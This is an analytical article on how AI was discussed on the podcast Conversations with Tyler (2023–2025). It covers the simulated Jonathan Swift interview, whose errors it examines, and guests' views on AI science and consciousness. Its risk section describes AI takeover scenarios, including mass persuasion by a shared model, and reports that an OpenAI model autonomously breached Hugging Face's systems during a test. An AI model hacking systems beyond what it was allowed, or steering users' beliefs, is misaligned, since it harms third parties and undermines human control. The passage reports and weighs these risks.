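# Artificial Intelligence on the Podcast Conversations with Tyler, 2023–2025

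## The podcast, its AI episodes and the interview with a simulated Jonathan Swift

*Conversations with Tyler* is an interview podcast that the economist Tyler Cowen has hosted since 2015. Cowen teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at the same university, produces the show. Cowen (2023) described it as "wide-ranging explorations" of guests' work, with a new conversation every other Wednesday. The show's list for newcomers, *New to the show?*, includes an ultramarathon designer, an ornithologist, a Renaissance historian and the novelist Margaret Atwood.

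Cowen prepares heavily and asks short, specific questions in quick succession, many of them unrelated to whatever the guest came to promote. In a recurring routine called "overrated or underrated", Cowen names a person, book or institution, and the guest says whether the world thinks too well or too poorly of it. Cowen also regularly asks about a guest's "production function", an economist's term for how inputs become output, which here means work habits, early mentors and how the guest gets so much done. There is little debate. Cowen may follow up once on a vague answer before changing the subject, so the transcripts contain many positions and rather few defences of them. When a claim goes unchallenged, Cowen may simply have chosen not to pursue it.

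### The AI episodes

Six episodes between March 2023 and December 2025 are largely about artificial intelligence. Episodes are numbered in order of release, so Sam Altman's comes before Cass Sunstein's, although Cowen recorded Altman's a week later.

| Episode | Recorded | Guest | Role at the time | Main AI subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (bonus) | 23 March 2023 | "Jonathan GPT Swift" | GPT-4 playing the satirist | Whether a language model can carry an interview in character |
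| 183 | 9 May 2023 | Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI start-up Inflection | What the new models can do for people |
| 242 | 28 March 2025 | Jack Clark | Co-founder and policy head of the AI company Anthropic | How unevenly AI will reach the economy |
| 259 | 17 October 2025 | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4 | Trust, persuasion and future models |
| 262 | 10 October 2025 | Cass Sunstein | Law professor at Harvard | Liberalism, and whether free speech covers AI |
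| 265 | 30 October 2025 | Alison Gopnik | Psychologist at Berkeley | AI as a tool for drawing on what other people know |

AI also came up in episodes mainly about other subjects. Cowen asked the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (episode 209) whether AI would solve the screen-time problem, and the record producer Rick Rubin (episode 169) whether it would write good songs.

When these guests talk about AI, they mostly mean large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the model's many billions of internal numbers so that the right word would have scored a little higher. After enough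 repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. The model can reproduce some famous passages word for word. But it can't look up a text unless its makers attach a search tool, and where its recall is poor, it produces likely words that may be wrong.

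Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Guests use the term loosely, and two of them may disagree about when AGI will arrive because they define it differently. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as booking a trip, paying a bill or writing and running code. The GPT-4 that played Swift was not an agent, because it only answered questions in prose.

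### How Cowen made the Swift episode

Jonathan Swift (1667–1745) was a Dublin-born Church of Ireland clergyman and political pamphleteer who wrote *Gulliver's Travels* and *A Modest Proposal*. In the latter, a straight-faced narrator recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Cowen recorded his interview with the simulated Swift nine days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and published it the following Wednesday.

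At the start of *Jonathan GPT Swift on Jonathan Swift*, Cowen (2023) explained how the interview was made. He put the questions to GPT-4, which answered in character, and he did not keep re-prompting it to get better answers. GPT-4 very often began with "As Jonathan Swift", and the editors removed that phrase. They also removed closing passages that repeated the answer and a few exchanges where both question and answer were boring, but left the rest verbatim. Robin Currie, a colleague at Mercatus, then read Swift's part aloud.

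These edits are light, but they all remove tics by which a reader in 2023 would have recognised ChatGPT. Many others remain: one answer opens "As Jonathan Swift, I shall offer my perspective", another concludes with "In essence" and a third with "In summary". Currie's voice is a bigger change than any of the cuts, because a performer supplies timing and character that the words may lack, so the transcript is a better basis for judging the model.

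### Church, coinage and progress

Cowen first asked why a man so sceptical of religious doctrine supported a state church. The model answered that church and state had to work together to keep order, and that an established church held back fanaticism and the multiplying sects. Cowen objected that an Anglican establishment in a Catholic country was more likely to cause unrest than to prevent it. The model acknowledged the contradiction, called the laws against Catholics "harsh and often unjust", and replied that a clergyman had limited influence. Cowen then asked how this attachment to the state church had shaped *Gulliver's Travels*. The model answered that the state church was perhaps not central to the book, and pointed instead to the Lilliputians' quarrel over how to crack an egg, a satire on religious disputes.

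A student could have used all of that, but very little of it sounds like Swift, who did not tend to write balanced paragraphs about the complexities of religion.

GPT-4's answers on money were also well informed but did not sound like Swift. In 1724 Swift, posing as a draper, wrote a series of pamphlets against William Wood, an Englishman who held a royal patent to mint copper halfpence for Ireland. GPT-4 correctly recounted that the Irish Parliament had not consented, that the *Drapier's Letters* roused the country, that the government withdrew the patent, and that Swift became a national hero. Cowen then asked what currency reform Swift would have preferred. GPT-4 gave a numbered list of four principles, after a preface saying that Swift had never set out a full plan and that these "can be inferred" from his opposition to Wood. It answered a question about Irish protectionism with another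 numbered list of four, with "Uneven development" among its headings. The preface was good scholarship, though, because making up a plan would have been easier.

Cowen also offered a theme for the whole of Swift's work, that moral and intellectual progress is very hard and nobody should take it for granted. GPT-4's reply only called this "perceptive" and restated it. It gave a much fuller answer when Cowen asked for the difference between Swift and the Enlightenment's enthusiasts for progress, in as few dimensions as possible. It answered that they differed on human nature. The enthusiasts thought reason and education could perfect people, while Swift thought folly and vice would persist despite both. This is a fair summary of a large subject, and it owes much to the tight wording of the question. Cowen supplied the thesis, the contrast and the limit on length. GPT-4 did not write the questions,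 and Hoffman remarked on the show six weeks later that it wrote dull ones.

GPT-4 handled irony less well. Cowen asked it to invent a clever and humorous question about *A Modest Proposal*, and it produced a decent one, in which an admirer calls Swift's culinary ideas "innovative and cost-effective" and asks for similar recipes for housing or healthcare. Cowen then asked how Swift would answer. The reply stressed "the importance of recognizing satire in my work" and said the key ingredient of any solution was "a healthy dose of reason and empathy". *A Modest Proposal* depends on a speaker who never reveals that he is being ironic. GPT-4 described irony accurately at several points in the interview, but it could not sustain it for two paragraphs here, even in answer to a question that invited it.

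### The writing machine of Lagado

In the third part of *Gulliver's Travels*, Gulliver visits the Academy of Lagado, a parody of learned bodies like the Royal Society, and sees a machine for composing books. Cowen asked the simulated Swift, itself the product of a text-generating machine, whether he had imagined that such a thing might ever be possible. It first replied in character that the machine was a satire on the belief that science could produce knowledge and wisdom automatically. It then spoke like a later commentator on Swift's work, saying it was fascinating that parts of the satire had come true and mentioning "computers and artificial intelligence", which Swift, who died in 1745, could not have known about.

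Cowen's question also contained a small error, and the model built its answer on it. Cowen described a machine that writes and prints books "on its own", and the model called it a device that worked "without any human intervention". Swift's machine requires a great deal of human labour, which is the joke. It is a large wooden frame of words on turning blocks. Forty pupils crank iron handles to shuffle the words, most of them then read along the rows for any three or four words that might make part of a sentence, and four of them write the fragments down.

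### Verdicts, jokes and a false couplet

"Overrated or underrated" tests whether a guest will commit to an opinion, and GPT-4's first answer was poor. It called John Donne "not overrated, but rather appropriately rated or even underrated", which ruled out only one of the possibilities. Cowen said "Let's try again" and offered Homer, whom the model called "underrated". It called the Royal Society "somewhat overrated", for a reason that fits the Academy of Lagado. Asked to choose between the Roman satirist Juvenal and the Greek satirist Lucian, it leaned towards Juvenal.

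The answer about Queen Anne was the weakest in the interview. Cowen invited the model to reply in puzzles and riddles if a straight answer would be politically inconvenient. It compared her to the captain of a ship in troubled waters, whom some may think overrated and others underrated, everything being "a matter of perspective and debate". That could describe any monarch, and the historical Swift had better material. Her government had promised £300 to anyone who identified the author of one of his pamphlets, and her death sent him back to Dublin, which he regarded as exile. A riddle that used either fact would have been worth hearing.

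Cowen then asked for a joke from Swift's time. The model answered that nobody tells secrets on a farm because the potatoes have eyes and the corn has ears, a joke it called "popular during my time". Barry Popik's *Why shouldn’t you tell a secret in a cornfield?* collects early printings of the corn half, and the oldest is from a New York newspaper of October 1863, 118 years after Swift died. A Dubliner could have made the pun earlier, since English speakers had talked of ears of corn for centuries and jokes can circulate long before anyone prints them. But there is no evidence that the joke was popular in Swift's time, and it sounds like one from a modern children's joke book.

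Asked for a joke that Swift would have found funny, GPT-4 offered a couplet "from my own work, *On Poetry: A Rhapsody*", a 1733 satire on hack poets and the patrons they flatter. The first line is "So geese in compass, figures may express", and in the second the geese teach "dull censors to be more or less". The model explained the couplet as meaning that critics are no more discerning than geese.

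Swift did not write this. The couplet is nowhere in the poem, and nobody needs to read to the end to become suspicious. Eddy (2022), in *On Poetry*, describes 494 lines of iambic tetrameter, which has four beats to the line:

- "So geographers, in Afric maps, / With savage pictures fill their gaps" is Swift, with four beats.
- "So geese in compass, figures may express" has five.

The false line also makes no sense, which is rare in Swift. It may be a garbled version of his lines about geographers, which share its opening "So ge-" and its suggestion of map-making, but that is a guess. The general mechanism is clearer. A model trained on many eighteenth-century couplets can produce the rhyme, the inversion and the sneer at critics without having retained the lines requested, and it is equally fluent either way. Elsewhere in the interview, GPT-4 did well on subjects covered in hundreds of books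 and web pages, such as Wood's halfpence and the egg dispute. It had much less material to draw on for a specific funny couplet from a less familiar poem, but nothing in the wording of its answer shows this.

### Stella, and whose coffee it was

Stella was Swift's name for Esther Johnson, a close companion from her youth until her death in 1728. Biographers still argue over whether the two married in secret. According to the model's answer, Swift "never confirmed nor denied the rumors" and the matter remained private. This fits poorly with the record, in which Swift always referred to himself as unmarried and Johnson called herself a spinster, but it is a reasonable summary of an unsettled dispute.

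Cowen then asked about the references in the correspondence to drinking Stella's "coffee". Those references are in Swift's letters to another woman, Esther Vanhomrigh, whom he called Vanessa. Coffee is a recurring private joke in those letters, and some readers have taken it for a sexual one. The mistake is easy to make, since the two women had the same first name and overlapped in Swift's life for years. A well-read guest would have corrected it, but GPT-4 accepted the premise. It placed the coffee in the *Journal to Stella* (the letters Swift sent from London to Johnson and her companion Rebecca Dingley) and suggested that the word "may have been a metaphor, a private joke, or an allusion". The Irish Times' *Forensics reveal secrets of Swift's bawdy love letters* reported on research at Oxford according to which Swift disguised endearments in the *Journal* as part of a "secret code of intimacy".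 GPT-4's remarks about playful codes are therefore true of the *Journal*, but it used them to explain a joke from the letters to Vanessa. This error is harder to catch than the couplet because the statements around it are accurate.

Cowen also asked for a concrete probability that Stella was, as rumour had it, the illegitimate daughter of Sir William Temple, the retired diplomat who employed Swift as a secretary and in whose household she grew up. After two sentences on how hard it was to assign one, the model put it at "perhaps around 10%". The rumour rests on little more than Temple's kindness to the girl, and the usual account is that her father was a merchant who died young, so a low number is right. Nobody can say whether it should be 10% or 2%, and the model didn't explain its choice. Still, asking for a figure produced a clearer answer than asking whether Donne was overrated or underrated.

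GPT-4 also wrongly described Temple as "my mother's employer" when explaining how Temple first noticed Swift's talent. Stella's mother was part of Temple's household, as companion to his sister, and the model appears to have confused her with Swift's mother.

Cowen closed by asking whether Swift would face death well. The model answered briefly and without hedging that death is "an occasion of the utmost joviality", a release from the follies of the world to a seat among the great wits, "chuckling from the sidelines". The answer is the best pastiche in the interview, but it is too cheerful as a portrait of Swift. He dreaded losing his mind, once compared himself to a tree that would "die at the top", and lost the power of speech about three years before he died. The model also did not mention Swift's own poem on the subject, *Verses on the Death of Dr. Swift*, in which ladies playing cards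 hear that the Dean is dead and ask what is trumps.

### How good was it?

When the episode came out, Cowen wrote in *My Conversation with Jonathan GPT Swift* that it was too "textbook-y" in parts, but "overall I was extremely impressed". Both judgments are fair. Only days after its public release, the program answered some thirty questions on theology, monetary policy and scatology, kept track of the conversation from one question to the next, and was right far more often than wrong. The textbook manner shows in its numbered lists, compliments to the questioner and tendency to explain jokes.

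Cowen also asked whether the persona was showing "censorship" or simulating the real Swift when it declined to say whether Swift had slept with Stella. The interview cannot settle this, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be careful about sexual subjects and Swift was guarded about his private life, so either cause would have produced much the same answer. The same problem affects the rest of the episode, since a model trained on Swift's recorded opinions can restate them whether or not anything in it resembles holding an opinion. Cowen ran the exchange once and trimmed it, with no scholar playing Swift for comparison, and he chose one of the most written-about authors in English. A simulated interview with an obscure contemporary of Swift's would probably have contained more invention.

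At the model's launch, OpenAI advised users to take "great care" with its outputs where the stakes were high, for instance by having a person review them or by giving the model additional context (Fortune, 2023). The stakes in this interview were low and Cowen was a well-qualified reviewer, but the excerpts he chose for the blog to show the model's humour included the lines about the geese, still attributed to Swift.

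## What the guests said AI can do, and whether it thinks

In the spring of 2023 it was unclear whether GPT-4 was an early step or close to the limit of what language models could do. Cowen asked Reid Hoffman about this on 9 May, in *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, and versions of the question came up with most of the later guests.

### An AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when results disappoint and funding dries up, as happened in the mid-1970s and again around 1990. Cowen had a milder one in mind, in which companies would spend ten years building applications of GPT-4, but no later model would feel like "witchcraft" compared with it, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-2. Hoffman replied that the chance of not getting at least five years of interesting progress "rounds to zero". He said companies could still tune GPT-4 for teachers, students and doctors even if models never improved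 on it. Cowen objected that those were applications. Hoffman then called the chance of no further astonishing leap "very low" and mentioned AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

AlphaFold was weak support for Hoffman's claim about GPT-4's successors, because it is a specialised program that learned from protein data. But Hoffman was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently 20 models choose experiments in AI research. On a scale where the best human attempt scores 1, GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 2.3. People inside the companies also failed to foresee some of this progress. Jack Clark told Cowen in March 2025 that he had "consistently underestimated AI progress". Anthropic staff were surprised by how much of the company's code Claude was writing, although the company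 had predicted it, for about that date, in documents from the year before.

Cowen also asked what was holding back the next stage. Hoffman ranked the constraints as "compute, then talent, then data". He included know-how as well as chips in compute, or processing power. The leading laboratories knew which arrangements of machines worked and how to manage a long training run, while groups without that know-how had followed openly published techniques and ended up with failed models. Compute and talent therefore overlap in his ranking. When Cowen asked Sam Altman in October 2025 what one thing would yield more compute, Altman said "Electrons", meaning electricity.

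Hoffman was optimistic, with reservations. He praised Altman's ambition but said Altman often expects things tomorrow that Hoffman doubts will arrive in Altman's lifetime. He gave no examples, so the remark can't be checked.

Hoffman also complained that GPT-4 was bad at asking questions. He had tried to get a batch of them from it and called the result a "complete failure", full of "vanilla" suggestions such as asking Cowen about macroeconomics in the next decade. Cowen, who used GPT-4 to suggest questions for most guests (though not, he insisted, for Hoffman), thought the fault lay partly in the request. He recommended asking for the weirdest imaginable question that combined science fiction novels with language models. Hoffman guessed that either of them could still come up with a better question than GPT-4 in a minute or two.

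### Altman's forecast about new science

By October 2025 the discussion had turned to whether AI could make discoveries. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman compared the situation with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He said GPT-3 had given a first glimmer of passing that test, and GPT-5 gave a first glimmer of "AI doing new science", such as a small result or a useful suggestion for a paper. He saw "a chance" that GPT-6 would be the model that "can really do it", but said laboratories would not have it in 2025. Cowen asked what a laboratory should do the morning after getting GPT-6. Altman suggested typing in the research questions the scientists were stuck on and seeing whether it proposed an idea or an experiment.

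The date was correct. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), at first for a limited set of organisations. The claim about science is harder to assess, because the most famous result of that month came from a different model.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents, 10,000 of them according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), proved that it can. The effort had begun only on 1 September and cost "millions of dollars",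 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Altman's general expectation came true within a year, but this result can't be credited to GPT-6 because the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

Credit is also disputed. OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they used the new model on the rest. Axios wrote that the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use the leading laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

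*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Each had a numerical answer that was easy to check and hard to guess, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The team had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found the mistakes were in the human solutions. The only problem Astra failed to solve asked for the equation behind a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

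So GPT-6 can do a good deal of scientific work. But Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a published result with known techniques, and they had told contributors to keep important open questions for their own papers. They knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by agents working alone. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at finding an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked to propose new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. They acknowledge that this is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is close to what Hoffman said about GPT-4 more than three years earlier.

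### Gopnik's library

Alison Gopnik, the Berkeley psychologist, doubts that any of this amounts to thinking. She set out her view in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded on 30 October 2025, and earlier in an article in *Science* with Henry Farrell and James Evans. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have an unusual ability to take information from other people and build on it.
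2. Writing, print, libraries and internet search are all techniques for doing this. Gopnik calls them cultural technologies.
3. Generative AI learns from what intelligent people have already produced, so it is no surprise that its output often resembles theirs.
4. It therefore belongs with print and libraries. The popular picture of a golem, a lifeless thing that someone has given a mind, is a mistake.

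Gopnik does not mean this as a put-down. She said that print changed the world a lot, while a kitten, which is a genuinely intelligent agent, probably won't.

Cowen objected to the move from the third step to the fourth, on which most of the argument depends. "That seems wrong to me," he said. He said the *Science* article did not cover reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These models could prove some theorems, he added, and almost every day they made a discovery, often minor, that had not been on the internet before. Gopnik replied that reasoning is itself a pattern in text. People have written down the steps they used to solve mathematical problems, and a model can find the statistical regularities in those steps and reproduce them elsewhere. Cowen answered that the models' builders could not fully explain how they worked, and that more scaling kept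 making them better at reasoning "of a unique sort".

Gopnik's reply leaves out part of how developers make these models. After training on text, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, such as sums or programs that must pass a test, and the training software makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. The model starts from human habits of reasoning, but this stage favors steps that work, whether or not they resemble human writing. Developers can therefore reward correctness directly in mathematics and programming. This weakens Gopnik's related claim that models hallucinate because their training rewards what people will like rather than what is true, though the claim describes training on human ratings well enough.

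Cowen said that GPT-5 would outperform a very good lawyer on a typical query and beat him in an economics exam. Gopnik replied, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" The written legal code contains more law than any lawyer remembers, but nobody thinks the code is a lawyer. Cowen then described giving the model and some economists a new economics problem he had invented. The model mostly won. This is a better example, because a library wouldn't contain a newly invented problem. Gopnik asked whether the model would reach a new insight about economics or only apply the existing apparatus. Cowen conceded that demand curves would still slope downwards, but said the model got the answer and perhaps the humans didn't.

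The physics results give both sides of this exchange some support. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, including some that depend on formulas from specialist papers. They infer that the leading models have memorised much of the literature, which is what Gopnik would expect. But memory was not enough for one problem, which required solvers to adapt a published calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong, as one would expect of a machine that passes on what people wrote. Astra adapted the calculation and got it right.

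Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested the two abilities separately. They gave five models 63 problems that asked for the derivation of a published result and 43 that asked what would follow if the conditions of a theory were different. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and, without tools, from 19% to 74% on the altered theories. The two sets may not be equally hard, so comparing their averages is not very informative, but the wide spread on the altered theories suggests that models differ in how well they can go beyond the text. Zhang and colleagues still found conceptual errors and missing arguments.

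### Gopnik's test

Gopnik said she would be impressed by models "actually designing experiments" that revealed something about the world that the people around them had not known. Her choice reflects her own research, in which she argues that small children learn as scientists do, by trying things out. On the show she described her two-year-old son banging, lifting and turning over an avocado that he was supposed to be eating with a spoon. Cowen said AI already designed such experiments in biology. Gopnik didn't respond to that and pointed instead to robotics, where machines were far behind on this sort of contact with the world. She also liked the joke that ChatGPT is the revenge of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, whose followers she credited with the idea that text is all you need.

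TasteVal comes close to her test, though its experiments are on AI systems. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes and runs the program, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next, within a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and limit, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model scores 2 if it reaches the same result as that expert in half the computing time.

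Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37) that lies entirely above the human standard. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The experts kept an advantage in checking whether results were due to chance, which matters for Gopnik's test. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

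To check whether the ideas were new, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. It found none with a component that was absent from the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either. Nearly three-quarters of them combined published parts. If Gopnik's standard is an idea with no precedent, two dozen capable researchers also failed to meet it in the time allowed, so it is hard to fault only the machines for falling short.

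TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can decide what is worth investigating, because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves. They chose tasks whose results are quick and easy to check. They warn that progress may slow if further gains come to depend on new ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes such evaluations for covering only narrow tasks with verifiable answers, and it draws on two case studies to support the conclusion in its title.

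The models also saw a score after every experiment, which gave them a clear number to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that score on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

Clark's position is somewhere between Cowen's and Gopnik's. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), a May issue of his newsletter Import AI, he argued that AI could already automate "a major component of AI R&D". In a comment under the issue on Import AI's site, he said he thought the evidence was thin for "big paradigm-shifting insights" at the frontier of science. Gopnik's position in October 2025 was also less fixed than the library comparison suggests, as she told Cowen, "We'll actually see what happens."

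### The poem that scores 10

Cowen's doubts were about art. He told Altman that GPT-5 was not very good at poetry, and guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model that could match the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate, but not his best. On a scale of 1 to 10, he saw a big gap between a Neruda poem rated 7 and one rated 10. He thought models might reach 8.8 within a few years, but perhaps never 10.

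His reason was how models are trained. Developers often grade a model's writing against a rubric, a list of qualities that earn points, and train the model to score higher. Cowen expected rubrics to become good enough to produce very good poems. But a great poem may be great for a quality that isn't on the list, and more training on the list could steer the model away from such poems.

Altman answered that developers can use other signals. He said people who can't write a 10 may still recognise one, and "that might be all that we need". Cowen doubted that today's readers could do even this. He thought that no living poet writes 10s and that humanity collectively decides what counts as a 10 over time, through a process that is "a little mysterious and history-laden". Altman granted the point but said the resulting judgments could still guide a model, whatever the process was.

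In principle they could, but a developer needs verdicts on thousands of new poems within weeks, and the process Cowen described can take generations. Old verdicts on old poems are plentiful, but a model trained on them learns what was great before, which is what worried Cowen. His one-year deadline passed in October 2026. Unlike the physics problems, the forecast had no answer key, and Cowen was its only named judge.

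Altman also predicted that a model would reach the 10 "and you won't care", because readers value a poem partly for the person who wrote it. He compared this to chess, where players know that computers are far better than they are but still care about beating a human opponent. Cowen replied, "I'll care. I promise." Hoffman had used the chess example on the show in 2023 to explain why people would keep reading one another's tweets, and said he had taken it from Cowen.

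### Potatoes, monkeys and moral patients

None of these tests can show whether a model experiences anything. Cowen raised the subject with Clark in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* by citing Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. As Cowen understood him, Hinton says today's AI systems are conscious. Cowen said "I believe he's crazy" but gave no argument.

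Clark did not agree or disagree outright. He said he "agonizes" about the question and writes short stories for his newsletter to work through it. He tells people at Anthropic that experimenting on potatoes is different from experimenting on monkeys. He thinks current models are still potatoes, but that there is "a clear line" past which they become monkeys and people's moral relationship to them changes. He also compared a model to a tongue without a brain. It responds to very complicated stimuli and has some impression of the world in the moment, but it does not seem to have a sense of self. His reason was that a model may have some awareness within its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time, but it lives in "a kind of infinite now" because nothing carries over when the session ends.

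The two images don't fit together well, since few people would call a severed tongue conscious in any sense, but Clark was willing to. The argument from memory also has problems. Engineers can give a model a store of notes from past sessions, and it would be odd if those notes made the difference between a potato and a monkey. Gopnik raised a more direct objection, although she was talking about people. Cowen asked her whether people with very weak episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's life, are less conscious, and she said no. Two- and three-year-olds have little of it, and she thinks this may make them more conscious than adults, because they are absorbed in the present. She also doubts that consciousness is one thing, any more than life turned out to be. If she is right, there may be no single threshold at which a model becomes conscious.

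When Cowen proposed that the authorities hunt down and shut off certain AI agents that have no owner, Clark replied that if agents are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, "turning them off introduces pretty significant ethical issues". He said Anthropic was working on how to get clearer about whether they are. He fears that people alive now will turn out to have been bystanders to "a great crime", the mistreatment of conscious beings before anyone had determined that they were conscious.

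## Risk and responsibility: takeover, persuasion, unowned agents and AI speech

Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, first came up on the show in May 2023, when Cowen set it aside while asking Hoffman about bots that nobody owns. After Hoffman urged caution, Cowen said, "Let's put aside destroying the world and killing people," and described a harmless bot that tells stories and comments on papers.

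He had given his reasons two months earlier in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a major technology, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He supported work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) and had funded some of it. But he wanted America to "take the plunge", because he thought the calm of recent decades was ending anyway and waiting might let China take the lead.

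Cowen's agnosticism is less neutral than it sounds. Many routes to losing control of AI could each be improbable and still add up to a serious chance. He also expected the good to "considerably outweigh" the bad, which is a long-run forecast. He pointed to fire and the printing press, which people were right to adopt without knowing what would follow, but such examples can only come from technologies that humanity survived. When asked whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he replied that staying on the ground was not an option. That is a reasonable answer to people who want to stop AI permanently, but it doesn't rule out going more slowly.

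Cowen's view changed little. Six days after the Hoffman recording, he said on EconTalk that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state, according to the description of the episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In 2025 he told Clark he was "more inclined to be an accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance quickly, and hoped the benefits would outpace the downsides. Hoffman also opposed a pause, because he thought better AI would help defenders. Some days Clark wanted new institutions to measure AI and respond to it, and on others he thought companies should create benefits as fast as possible and let society adjust. Cowen suspected "we're stuck with the latter".

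Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that Cowen and Altman conducted their 2025 interview on the understanding that neither would mention existential risk or the likelihood that AI would transform the world. He was largely right about the questions. Cowen asked about hotel commissions, advertising and the price of food, but never whether AI might wipe people out. He came closest when he asked what governments should do about an agent that nobody could simply turn off. The complaint is less fair to Altman, who talked about an AI running OpenAI and about "vastly superhuman intelligence", and brought up an AI takeover himself in the last few minutes. Cowen replied in two sentences and went on to his final question.

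Altman most wanted to ask an expert what the first prompt should be when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is ready to start. He had already sent this question to the Dalai Lama through an acquaintance. But he stipulated that the system was "safety-tested" and that people could still supervise it, which assumes that somebody has already solved the problem that worries Mowshowitz.

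### Taking over the world by accident

Altman raised the risk of AI takeover after discussing "LLM psychosis", the delusions that a chatbot can encourage in vulnerable users. He called it "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and said OpenAI had annoyed most of its users by restricting ChatGPT because of it. He then divided people who think about AI safety into two camps. One worries about bad people using AI to cause great harm, and the other about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and might deliberately seize power. Altman found another possibility "much scarier", that models "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model and it keeps learning from them, it may slowly convince them all of something without anyone intending it.

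"As a professor, I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually," Cowen replied. Altman said, "I hope you're right."

Cowen's experience is relevant to propaganda, but less so to what Altman described. Students know that a professor is trying to convince them, they hear other professors, and the course ends after a few months. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter isn't on guard against an argument, and may go on using it for years. Altman also said in the same interview that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and a nudge too weak for any one user to notice could still change what a society believes if it pushed that many people the same way.

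Cowen could have given a better reply by pointing out that Altman's story depends on the whole world using one model. He had told Clark in March that at least six firms were competing. Rival models might influence people in different directions, though less so if they are trained on much the same text. Researchers could test Cowen's claim about persuasion by having a chatbot argue for a policy and then surveying the participants. But testing Altman's fear would require a comparison over years between people who use a model and similar people who don't.

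The law would also struggle with accidental persuasion. In the 2025 episode *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI*, Sunstein proposed a legal right not to be manipulated. By manipulation he meant trickery that makes it hard for people to think a choice through, even when every statement is true. He would start with flagrant cases, such as a seller who buries a monthly charge in the terms. When persuasion is accidental, nobody is playing a trick, and there may be no victim who could name a loss.

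Misaligned AI got more attention over the following year. Common Dreams reported that in 2026 OpenAI admitted one of its models had "autonomously breached" the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during an internal test. Breaking into one company is far less than taking over the world, but OpenAI's agents caused harm that OpenAI had not intended, and they did it by hacking, without having to persuade anybody. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (September 2026) reported that Altman called the next generation of models "sobering for everybody" and expected companies to slow their releases while their controls caught up.

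### The agent nobody owns

Cowen asked three guests what the law should do about an AI agent that has no owner anyone can trace or sue.

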